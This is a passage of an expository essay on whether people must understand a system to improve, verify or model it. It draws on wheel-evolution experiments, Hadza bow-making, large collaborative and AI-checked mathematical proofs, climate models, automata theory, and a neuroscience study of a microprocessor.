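Self-ratings also can't show whether an explanation is correct. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson says on the cycling website road.cc that she wanted to measure accuracy directly and has tested more than 200 students and parents at open days. She asked people to add the missing parts to a sketch of a bicycle. Her paper *The science of cycology* reports frequent and serious mistakes, such as running the chain round both wheels. Nobody could steer a bicycle built that way, because the chain would hold the front wheel in line with the back one. Cycling experts and people with a real bicycle in front of them made fewer mistakes,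 but both groups still made some.

Lawson's explanation is that people don't need to remember what they can see by moving their eyes. That can't explain ignorance of the mind, because nobody can see how it works. But in both cases, people might mistake being able to use something for understanding it. A woman who is good at remembering names could easily believe she knows how her memory works.

### A wheel that got faster

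In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that seemed to show that people can improve a device without understanding it any better than those who only use it. Springer Nature Communities' *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes the experiment from the point of view of researchers who later challenged the result.

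Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible settings. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two settings and how fast the wheel had rolled with each. The students' pay depended partly on how well the next person did.

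Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, and a centre of mass that starts high and towards the downhill side helps it accelerate. Moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best wheel is a compromise between the two.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which cut a run from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their attempts, the students saw ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there was no difference. They averaged 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. Random guessing would have averaged 3.3.

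A chain of people can improve a wheel without understanding why their changes work, because each person can start from the better of two inherited wheels, try a change, and undo it if the wheel gets slower.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. These chains improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Those who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the axle did better on questions about that principle and worse on questions about the centre of mass. The reverse was true of those who inherited a theory about the centre of mass. Students tended to build only the kind of wheel their theory favoured, so they saw little of what other wheels did.

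Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, later found that inherited theories narrowed what people tried, whether or not the theories were accurate. They give an example from early jet engines. Designers arbitrarily chose to attach the turbine blades near the inner end of the airfoil, which let heat spread into the disc that held the blades. Engineers then had to make the disc from a heavy, expensive and less reliable steel, and for many years nobody noticed that the attachment point was the cause.

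### What the test of understanding missed

Even the students in the original experiment had some understanding, though an imperfect one, according to the researcher Olivier Morin. He points out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided moving the weights in ways that reduced both acceleration and speed.

The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon objected that "No difference" was always a wrong answer on the test, which the students didn't know. Someone who assumed that each of the three answers was right about equally often might have chosen it three times in ten and lost those marks however much she understood. Osiurak's team built a copy of the wheel and wrote two new 24-question tests without that option. They also tested people who had never used the wheel. According to Springer Nature Communities, this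 time understanding rose over the generations along with speed.

Osiurak's team found the same in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, where people received only partial or degraded information from the person before them. The wheels in different chains still became more alike, which blind copying can't easily explain because people had less to copy. Osiurak's explanation is that people use technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects will behave, to reconstruct a good design from incomplete information.

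A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They gave the original ten-pair test without its "no difference" option, and also scored the written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and people who wrote better ones also tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the ten-pair test were not related to wheel speed or to the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels but were then asked to compare pictures of them.

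They also doubt how much the experiment reveals about traditional tools. Participants set the weights on a computer while someone else adjusted the wheel, and many did not notice at first that the room contained a real wheel.

The three experiments do not show whether better understanding made the wheels faster. People who inherited fast wheels may just have had better examples to use when writing a theory.

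### Removing everything there was to understand

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested what reasoning contributes by varying how much of it people could do. Their two experiments involved 900 people. Some adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders and saw only how much money each setting earned. They didn't know that the sliders stood for weights on a wheel, but each setting earned the same amount as it did for the first group. A third group used the same sliders, but the researchers had shuffled the payments at random among the settings, so reasoning couldn't help anyone predict which new setting would pay well.

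Earnings rose over the generations in all three groups, including the one with shuffled payments, where people could improve only by finding a good setting by luck and passing it on. Because that group had nothing to understand, its gains are much stronger evidence than a low test score that improvement does not require understanding.

People did better when there was a pattern to find, but the first experiment exaggerated the difference because most people started with all the sliders in equal positions, which happened to pay well with the real pattern. In the second experiment, one weight was twice as heavy as the others and the aim was to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible while still descending, so equal settings no longer gave anyone an early advantage. People who could use the pattern still earned about 4 pence more per attempt, out of a possible 40.

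Most of that advantage arose in the first three generations. After that, the most promising settings were close to ones in which the wheel didn't roll at all and people earned nothing. A rough idea of what makes a wheel slow was enough to find the right range of settings, but not to avoid the ones within it that would stop the wheel. Saral and colleagues argue that further progress would depend largely on people keeping chance improvements.

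Knowing that the task involved a wheel did not raise earnings. People who saw the wheel began with more sensible settings, but those who saw only sliders caught up. This counts against Osiurak's view that reasoning about physical objects has a special role, at least in a task with four adjustable parts and a score after every attempt.

### Bows and bitter manioc

Researchers who study how technology evolves disagree about how much its makers need to understand. The "cognitive niche" hypothesis is that people invent and refine tools within a lifetime by working out causes and effects. Under the "cultural niche" hypothesis, improvements accumulate over generations, and the people who use them often don't know why they work.

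Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood tested these ideas with the Hadza, a people of northern Tanzania, some of whom live largely by hunting and gathering. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), more than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own as young as three. The researchers asked 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. For example, they asked whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the string sat further from the inside of the bow.

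The bow-makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than a wish to improve the bow. The researchers found no sign that older men knew more, so decades of making and using bows may teach a man little about the mechanics that he didn't know when young. No men stood out as knowing significantly more than the rest. However, a man might answer a question about the mechanics wrongly and still adjust the string correctly by feel. The Gothenburg researchers made a similar complaint about the wheel test. Harris thinks that both hypotheses could be partly right, and that bow-makers may understand some parts of the design and inherit the others.

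The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives another example in *The Secret of Our Success*. Bitter manioc is a starchy root that can release cyanide when eaten. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. According to Henrich, boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but people who ate roots prepared that way for years could still be poisoned. A woman who skipped the other steps would save a lot of work and notice no harm for a long time. Henrich argues that she does better to trust the custom than her own reasoning.

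Nobody recorded how the Tukanoan method arose, so we can't tell how much reasoning went into it. People can learn from the bitterness and vomiting that the root is poisonous, which gives them a reason to try washing it more thoroughly. Portuguese traders introduced manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and farmers there developed their own ways of soaking and fermenting it, although cyanide poisoning still occurs. The example is convincing about the slow harm, which is very hard to trace to its cause, but it doesn't show that people began without understanding what they were doing.

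Even copying may take some understanding. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* reviews research on tool use and concludes that people need to understand causes to copy how someone else uses a tool. For example, a girl who watches her mother grate manioc has to realise that the pressure on the root matters and her mother's humming doesn't.

### How far a brain is like a bow

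Many cyclists know little about bicycle chains, but they can still ride because an engineer worked out where the chain should go. A Hadza bow-maker relies on earlier bow-makers, who copied the bows that shot well, and perhaps none of them understood the whole design either. Natural selection shaped the brain in a roughly similar way, by preserving what worked, so people can think well while knowing little about their brains. This supports the no-benefit argument's claim that good performance needs little insight.

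The study does not suggest that the knowledge the bow-makers lacked is out of reach. Other people had found it through experiments and engineering research on bows, not by using them for longer. Harris and his colleagues marked the bow-makers' answers against that research.

The bows also cast doubt on the premise that people must understand a thing before they can model it, if a working copy counts as a model. A bow-maker with only partial understanding can make a bow that kills game. But he can copy a finished bow by eye and find out within seconds how well his copy shoots. To copy a brain by similar trial and error, someone would need to see its parts in enough detail and have a quick way to tell whether a change had made the copy better or worse.

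### When understanding is worth having

People can use a device without understanding it as long as it works, conditions stay the same and nobody wants to change it. But when a bicycle chain comes off, for example, the rider has to know where it goes to put it back on.

Our ancestors had little use for that kind of knowledge about their brains. A man who knew exactly which nerve cells had failed could have done nothing about it, so *g*, the average gain from such insight, would have been close to zero. But if he knew that he made poor decisions when he was tired, he could wait until morning. We should therefore expect selection to have favoured insight mainly into features of the mind that people could do something about, such as feelings of doubt and tiredness, rather than into the chemistry of nerve cells.

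Unfamiliar conditions also make understanding more useful. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes a hypothetical group of people who believe that arrows with hawk feathers fly best because hawks fly fast. They make good arrows, but their theory gives them no reason to try turkey feathers. Someone then realises that hawk feathers work because they form a spiral on the arrow, and that twisted turkey feathers would do the same. Turkey feathers are easier to find, so everyone can then make good arrows.

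Knowing how one's own mind works can help in a similar way when its usual methods fail. Distant things tend to look hazy, and people unconsciously use haze to judge how far away they are. A traveller from a misty coast who arrives in clear mountain air may think that a peak is much closer than it is. If she knew how she judged distance, she could correct the mistake before setting out. Without that knowledge, she could still learn from a few exhausting walks. Insight has its greatest advantage over trial and error when mistakes are dangerous or there is no time for repeated attempts. This fits the results of Saral and colleagues, in which reasoning helped most in the early generations, before people had inherited good settings. Most new problems, though, such as meeting an unknown snake, call for knowledge of the problem rather than of the mind.

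People who want to redesign something benefit even more from understanding it. For most of human history nobody could redesign a brain, but people eventually designed things to suit it, such as written numerals, school lessons and aircraft controls. A cockpit designer needs to know how many dials a pilot can watch at once. Natural selection has had little time to respond to such needs, so a lack of inborn insight into attention is weak evidence about how useful that insight is now.

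Partial insight can also be worse than none. In the wheel experiment, people with a theory about one principle lost about as much understanding as they gained. A brain surely has many more principles to learn, so the losses could easily be larger than the gain. For example, a student who knows that repetition helps her memory may reread her notes all evening and never discover that testing herself works better.

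## Scientific models that no single person understands

A student working alone has only her own partial theory of how her memory works. Scientists can combine what they know, and may produce a model that none of them understands as a whole. If they can build good models this way, modelling a mind might not require anyone to understand all of it.

### A paper with 99 authors

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He considers it rational to rely on other people's knowledge for something one cannot check oneself, which is what epistemic dependence means. He writes that someone who refused to depend on anyone would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs" (quoted in *Experts,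 Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*).

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper on short-lived particles that had 99 authors. Some built equipment, some collected data, and groups in different places analysed it. No one person could have done the whole experiment, because it would have taken too long and nobody had all the skills. Hardwig adds that many coauthors of such a paper don't even know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

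### Who knows the result

One possible answer, which Hardwig rejects, is that nobody does, because a person who knows something must have the evidence for it. A physicist who has only a colleague's word for part of the analysis can't answer an objection to that part, so it is reasonable to doubt that she knows it. But by this standard people know hardly any modern science, and they don't know their own dates of birth, for which they have only their parents' word and a certificate.

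Another answer is that each physicist can know the result through the others. In a 1991 paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, Hardwig argued that this knowledge depends on her colleagues' characters. They must be competent and honest, including about the limits of their competence. Scientists rarely repeat each other's experiments in full, so she can't replace this trust with checks of her own. Trust without evidence may be a poor basis for knowledge, but *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects Hardwig's view that beliefs held on trust don't rest on evidence. Everyday cases support this objection. For example, a passenger who can't fly a plane still has excellent evidence that pilots can.

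Or perhaps only the group knows, since only the group has all the evidence. Shieber defends a version of this idea in *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology*, using an example from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines. Babbage described how Gaspard de Prony produced enormous mathematical tables in France in the 1790s. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second team worked out the starting numbers, and 60 to 80 others only added and subtracted. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, which grow by 2 each time. Someone can find the next square, 25, by adding 2 to 7 and then adding the resulting 9 to 16, without knowing what a square is. According to Babbage, nine-tenths of the people doing the sums knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

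However, a group can have all the evidence and still miss what follows from it. Suppose one team in a company finds that a fuel catches fire at 200 degrees, and another finds that the engine reaches 250. If the teams never talk, it would be odd to say the company knows its engine is dangerous. A group needs a way to combine its members' knowledge, as de Prony's mathematicians did when they planned the work.

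Dewitt argues in *Group agency and epistemic dependency* that a group can have beliefs without its members losing theirs, because a person can rely on a group as she would on an expert.

### A proof that nobody has read

People also depend on machines for steps they can't check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, a result Kempe mistakenly thought he had proved in 1879.

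Appel and Haken used Kempe's strategy. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If it had a country with only three neighbours, a mapmaker could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it. So the smallest map that needs five colours has no such country. Every map has some country with five neighbours or fewer, and Kempe's mistake was in the case of five. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of them, and then used over 1,000 hours of computer time to show that it can't contain any.

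The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and see that each step follows. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. He concluded that people accept the theorem partly on experimental evidence from a computer, and that calling the argument a proof changes what the word means. He compared relying on the computer to imaginary Martian mathematicians accepting "Simon says" as a step in a proof because they so admire a genius named Simon.

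Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way to check it, not part of what makes it a proof. Surveying is also fallible, since mathematicians surveyed Kempe's short argument for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Unlike Simon, a computer runs a program that other people can inspect or replace. In 1997 another team published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, and Georges Gonthier later wrote the entire argument in a form that a general-purpose proof checker could verify.

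People therefore have very good reasons to believe the theorem. But hundreds of separate cases do little to explain why four colours are enough, and Tymoczko's complaint is still valid on this point.

### The enormous theorem

Even a proof written entirely by people can be too long for anyone to survey. A collection of transformations is a group if doing any two in succession gives one in the collection, and if each can be undone by one in the collection. For example, the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, a result called the classification theorem.

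The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Daniel Gorenstein proposed a 16-step plan in 1972 and helped organise the teams, according to Ronan's *The Classification*. The parts of the work depended on each other, so when someone discovered a new simple group, the others had to check whether it could occur inside a larger, undiscovered group. Most experts thought the list was complete by about 1980, but one large case remained unproved until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published two volumes on it in 2004.

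By then the experts were growing old. In 2015 Scientific American compared the proof to the stones of the Great Pyramid scattered across the Sahara, with only a few people knowing how they fit together. Solomon recounts that Gorenstein and Richard Lyons, whom he later joined, had decided to write out a complete proof in a series of volumes. Others are still continuing the series. The University of Warwick explains that nobody can realistically check the original proof, and includes a joke about mathematicians relying on the classification without understanding its proof.

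In October 2026 the company Axiom released a version of the proof that a computer had checked in full. Over 24 days, its staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to verify every step. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published work. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) describes the most serious one, a 1986 proof that relied on a false assertion. Axiom had to find another proof of the same theorem. The classification was correct, but for forty years mathematicians had mistakenly thought that they had a complete proof of it.

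Some problems arise when one person's work relies on another's. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which reports on a separate effort to translate this literature into Lean, found inconsistent definitions of one kind of group, the Suzuki 2-group. If one author proves something about a narrow class of groups, and another applies it to a wider class with the same name, each paper may look correct when checked on its own.

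### What a computer cannot check

A computer can check that a proof is valid, but people have to check that it proves what they think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for "natural numbers", forgetting that these include zero in Lean. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this false statement, but a statement that is wrong because it is too weak may be easy to prove.

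In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without such a proof. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, and there is also a Lean version.

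Five outside experts examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer check settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question was whether it proved the theorem that was announced. They compared the formal proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the written one. One of the five, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Witten.

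The committee found that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak. It established that a theory with certain properties exists, but those properties did not guarantee that the theory was Yang–Mills. Similarly, proving that a box contains a four-legged animal doesn't prove that the animal is a cat. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. It then planned meetings to help other scientists understand the result, which shows that its members thought there was more to do even after a valid proof of the right theorem.

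Even the statement of a theorem can be too long for most people to check. The definitions needed to state Axiom's classification theorem take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and it describes the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that they are right. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But a definition that was too broad might go unnoticed, because a list with extra items can still include every simple group.

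### Climate models and epistemic opacity

Climate scientists have no theorem to prove, so they need other grounds for trusting their models. Separate teams usually write the modules for the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land, and another program passes heat, water and momentum between them. In early versions, the atmosphere and ocean modules often gave reasonable results alone but drifted towards an unrealistic climate when joined. Modellers compensated by adding artificial corrections to the heat and water passing between air and sea, until better modules made most of them unnecessary.

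The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that climate models have only "fuzzy modularity". Teams adjust each module until the whole model works well, so one module may compensate for another's faults. When the model's output is wrong, it can be nearly impossible to tell which module is responsible, and replacing a module with a more accurate one can make the results worse.

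Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque if no being like her could ever know them all. Someone who did one sum every second for 80 years without sleeping would do about 2.5 billion. A single processor core can do that many in about a second, and climate simulations run on thousands of cores for weeks. Opacity in this sense is different from being hidden from introspection, because a process that someone can't introspect may still be simple enough for a scientist to follow.

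Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can show a computation to be reliable without following every step. They can test the program against known solutions and observations, see whether its results survive small changes, and consider how well similar methods have worked before. Sometimes checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a computer factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can check the result by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the computer found them.

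Random tests can also put an upper limit on how often a program is likely to be wrong. If a program is wrong in at least 1% of cases, its chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it passes all 300, we can therefore be fairly confident that it is wrong in less than 1% of cases. But this applies only to the kinds of cases tested, so it can't tell us how often a climate model will be wrong about the weather of 2090, which nobody can test it on.

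Scientists can't yet check a climate model's forecasts for future decades, so the closest substitute is to check past forecasts. After the volcano Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and colleagues used a model to predict that the world would cool by about half a degree Celsius, and it did. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with what happened later. Fourteen matched the observed warming once the researchers allowed for differences between the expected and actual amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. Scientists also trust the models in new conditions because parts of them rely on well-tested physics, such as the conservation of energy, which scientists understand even though they can't follow the whole model.

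### Whether understanding needs a person

Some philosophers think this misses what makes science worthwhile. Michael Strevens holds that a person understands something only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. On this view, a hundred mathematicians don't understand why the classification is true just because each of them grasps one part of it. Henk de Regt ties understanding to skill. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see at once that squeezing it will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls more often.

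Understanding is also harder to pass on than knowledge. A clerk can learn from an engineer that metal fatigue brought down a bridge, and may then know why it fell, but he won't be able to say which other bridges are in danger. A defender of group understanding could answer that the clerk's office as a whole can identify them, because it employs the engineer. That answer works when the office already knows whom to ask, but less well when a new question requires someone to connect two experts' fields, as with the fuel and the engine.

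De Regt and Strevens are describing an achievement that Hardwig's physicists could lack while still knowing their result, so the views mostly don't conflict. People can also use simple models to understand what complicated ones do. The climate scientist Isaac Held argued in 2005 that his field needs a whole range of models for this reason. The simplest has one equation, in which the Earth gives off as much energy as it absorbs:

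> *σT*⁴ = 238 watts per square metre

Here *T* is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero, and *σ* is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Solving for *T* gives about 255 degrees, or −18 °C, but the average surface temperature is about 15 °C. Gases that trap heat near the surface cause most of the difference. A student can understand this explanation in an afternoon, but she can't use it to predict how much rain will fall in Spain. In Hayek's terms, she has an explanation of the principle, and the large model supplies some of the detail.

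Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in a 2024 article in *Nature* that AI tools may lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand what they study, and may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those they can test with the tools. They may also forget that the tools reflect the choices of the people who made them. Agreement between ten laboratories is strong evidence if they worked independently, but much weaker if they all used the same program, because a flaw in the program could distort all ten results in the same way.

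### A model in five parts

In an invented example, five teams model a city's water supply. One models rainfall, and the others model the river, the reservoir, the pipes and household use. Each team still has to understand its own module, but nobody understands all five.

The river team reports each day's average flow, but the reservoir team takes this number to be the day's peak. During a storm, the average is 50 cubic metres per second and the peak is 120. The dam's overflow channel can carry only 100, so the combined model wrongly shows that the dam is safe. Both modules do what their teams intended, so testing each one separately would not reveal the mistake. Somebody has to understand what the number means to both teams, but doesn't need to know how either team does its calculations.

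Somebody must also understand what the tests measure. Suppose that households use 80 units of water a day and the pipes leak 20, while in the model households use 90 and the pipes leak 10. Both totals are 100, so the model matches the city's records. When the city repairs half the leaks, the actual total falls to 90, but the model predicts 95. Someone who realised that the records tested only the total could have asked for another measurement, such as the flow at night, when most of the water leaving the reservoir is lost to leaks.

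So modelling requires the teams in this example to have a good deal of understanding between them, but it doesn't require any one person to understand the whole model.

The example also shows the difference between having a working model, having good reason to trust it, and understanding why it makes its predictions, which people easily confuse. Once the teams have corrected these mistakes, the city has a working model. An official who buys the software without seeing any test results has that model too, but little reason to trust it. The engineer who designed the tests has good reason to trust it, but she may have no idea why it predicts a shortage every September.

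A researcher who can't follow the calculations in a reservoir model's five modules can still experiment on the model to find out why it predicts a shortage. If she keeps household use constant all year, the shortage disappears, but if she spreads the rain evenly over the year, the shortage hardly changes. She now understands that the shortage comes from people using more water in summer and has little to do with dry weather.

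## Attempts to model brains and behaviour

Psychologists can choose what a person sees and hears and record what the person does, but then they have to work out what kind of mind would behave that way. They can rarely change parts of the mind to find out, as a researcher can change any part of a reservoir model to find out why it predicts a shortage.

### What behaviour leaves open

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore worked out how much an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. *Quantum automata* describes his experiments, in which the experimenter enters a finite series of inputs, watches the outputs, and tries to infer the state the machine started in.

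Suppose a sealed box has a button that switches a lamp on and off. The machine inside might have two states, "on" and "off", or it might cycle through four, with the lamp on in the first and third and off in the second and fourth. Both machines respond identically to every series of presses, so nobody can tell from outside which one is in the box. Anyone who opened the box could tell, because two states need only one on-off switch and four states need two.

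Two psychological theories could similarly agree about everything a person will ever do but disagree about what happens in her brain. The difference matters to someone who wants to explain her behaviour or know what an injury would do to it, though not to someone who only wants to predict her. If the only switch in the two-state machine jams, the lamp stops changing, but one of the switches in the four-state machine can jam without affecting the lamp. Psychologists have clues that Moore's experimenter lacked, such as how long people take to answer. Someone who works out 6 × 7 by adding sixes will usually be slower than someone who remembers the answer.

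Moore also proved that a test can destroy the information it was meant to reveal. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Moore's example was a machine with four states, A to D, and two inputs, which we can think of as buttons. The machine has a lamp that is lit only in state D.

| State | Left button leads to | Right button leads to |
|---|---|---|
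| A | C | D |
| B | C | A |
| C | D | D |
| D | B | B |

Suppose the machine starts in A. If the experimenter presses the left button, the lamp stays off and the machine is in C. It would also be in C if it had started in B, so she can't find out later which of the two it started in. If she presses the right button instead, the lamp lights, but it would also have lit if the machine had started in C. Either way, she can't establish that it started in A. With two identical machines in the same state, she could find out by pressing a different button on each.

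Questioning people can change them. A man who has to explain why he likes a painting may like it less afterwards, and nobody can restore his earlier state of mind to ask him something else. Experimenters could reset a copy of him and ask it another question, which is one reason to want a copy even if it explains nothing by itself.

### How hard it is to find a theory

In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) imagine a scientist who has a perfect list of situations and what someone did in each. She wants a theory that fits the list and is short enough to publish. They prove that no efficient procedure can find one for every possible list. A procedure is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's length. If each extra observation doubles the time, 100 observations take about 10³⁰ steps, and fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have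 passed since the universe began. Even if the theory has to fit only half of the observations, no efficient procedure works for every list. If the theory can be any length, there may be no procedure that always works, however slow.

Checking a theory is much easier than finding one. Rich and colleagues show that a scientist who came across a short theory that fitted the list could quickly confirm the fit. They therefore don't consider cognitive science hopeless, but they advise against trying to reduce it to a fixed set of rules. Scientists who all follow the same rules may think they are searching every possible theory when they are searching only a small fraction.

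These results concern procedures that must work for every list, including lists far stranger than a person would produce. No known method quickly solves every Sudoku of every size, but people finish the ones in newspapers. The results also apply to any other system studied only through its behaviour. They would apply to the stomach if it were studied that way, but physiologists made progress with it partly by looking inside.

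Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) draw a stronger conclusion in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They say they have proved that creating a system with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. Their proof concerns methods that learn to predict behaviour from examples. Suppose someone has a supply of questions with yes-or-no answers, and knows that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no such program does noticeably better than chance. Computer scientists consider deciding which is true to be intractable. An efficient method that could learn any learnable behaviour would solve this problem, because someone could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program does better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

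Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof is flawed because it allows the examples to follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns as scrambled as an encrypted message. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test collection, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones, although programs do both.

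Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. He also considers repairing the proof by arguing that people can follow algorithms, so some of their behaviour may be as unpredictable as encryption. But people usually need pencil and paper for such algorithms, and failing to predict the result when someone encrypts a message with a secret key tells us little about that person's mind.

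Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely on a different sense of complexity. They argue that no model can capture human cognition in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, roughly those where past averages are a poor guide to the future. But the weather is complex too, and forecasters predict it well for a few days and poorly for a few months. So complexity is a good reason to expect models to fail beyond some range, but not everywhere. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that AI systems got some of their high test scores because they had seen the questions in training. That can't explain how AI agents wrote a checked proof of the classification theorem, since nobody had written one before.

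### A chip on the dissecting table

Scientists who can look inside a system have much more evidence, but they may still not know how to use it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors that engineers already understood at every level. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and analysed the chip as a neuroscientist might analyse a brain.

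Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording tried this on a chip that ran video games, disabling one transistor at a time. Some transistors made no difference when disabled, others stopped every game, and a few stopped only one. Those few did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only one of the games happened to need. Someone who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that a transistor existed specifically to run Donkey Kong.

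Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last dot on the screen, as neuroscientists look for cells that respond to a particular sight. They found some, but these had no direct role in setting the brightness. Another method, which summarises the activity of many transistors as a few shared patterns, recovered the regular beat of the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory. But Jonas and Kording recognised these signals because they already knew the chip's design. None of the methods revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which a textbook would explain first.

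These results cast doubt on particular methods, but they don't show that neuroscience must fail. A more careful experimenter could have run tiny programs that each used one instruction, instead of whole games. A chip may also be harder to analyse with these methods than a brain, because a single broken transistor can stop a chip, whereas people lose nerve cells all the time without noticing.

Enthusiasts had made the simulation by photographing the chip through a microscope, tracing its transistors and wires, and treating each transistor as a simple switch. Their copy could run the games, and they could use it to predict what any transistor would do next. They had understood the chip in the fifth sense of "understanding", building a working copy. The neuroscientists applied their methods to the same copy and did not arrive at even a general explanation.

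### What an emulation needs

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed treating brains in much the same way. Engineers would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, scan the slices, turn the images into a description of the cells and their connections, and run that description on a computer. Hayek had allowed that people who knew the brain's principle might build such a machine. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers would need detailed knowledge of how the parts behave, but not a theory of how the whole brain produces thought.

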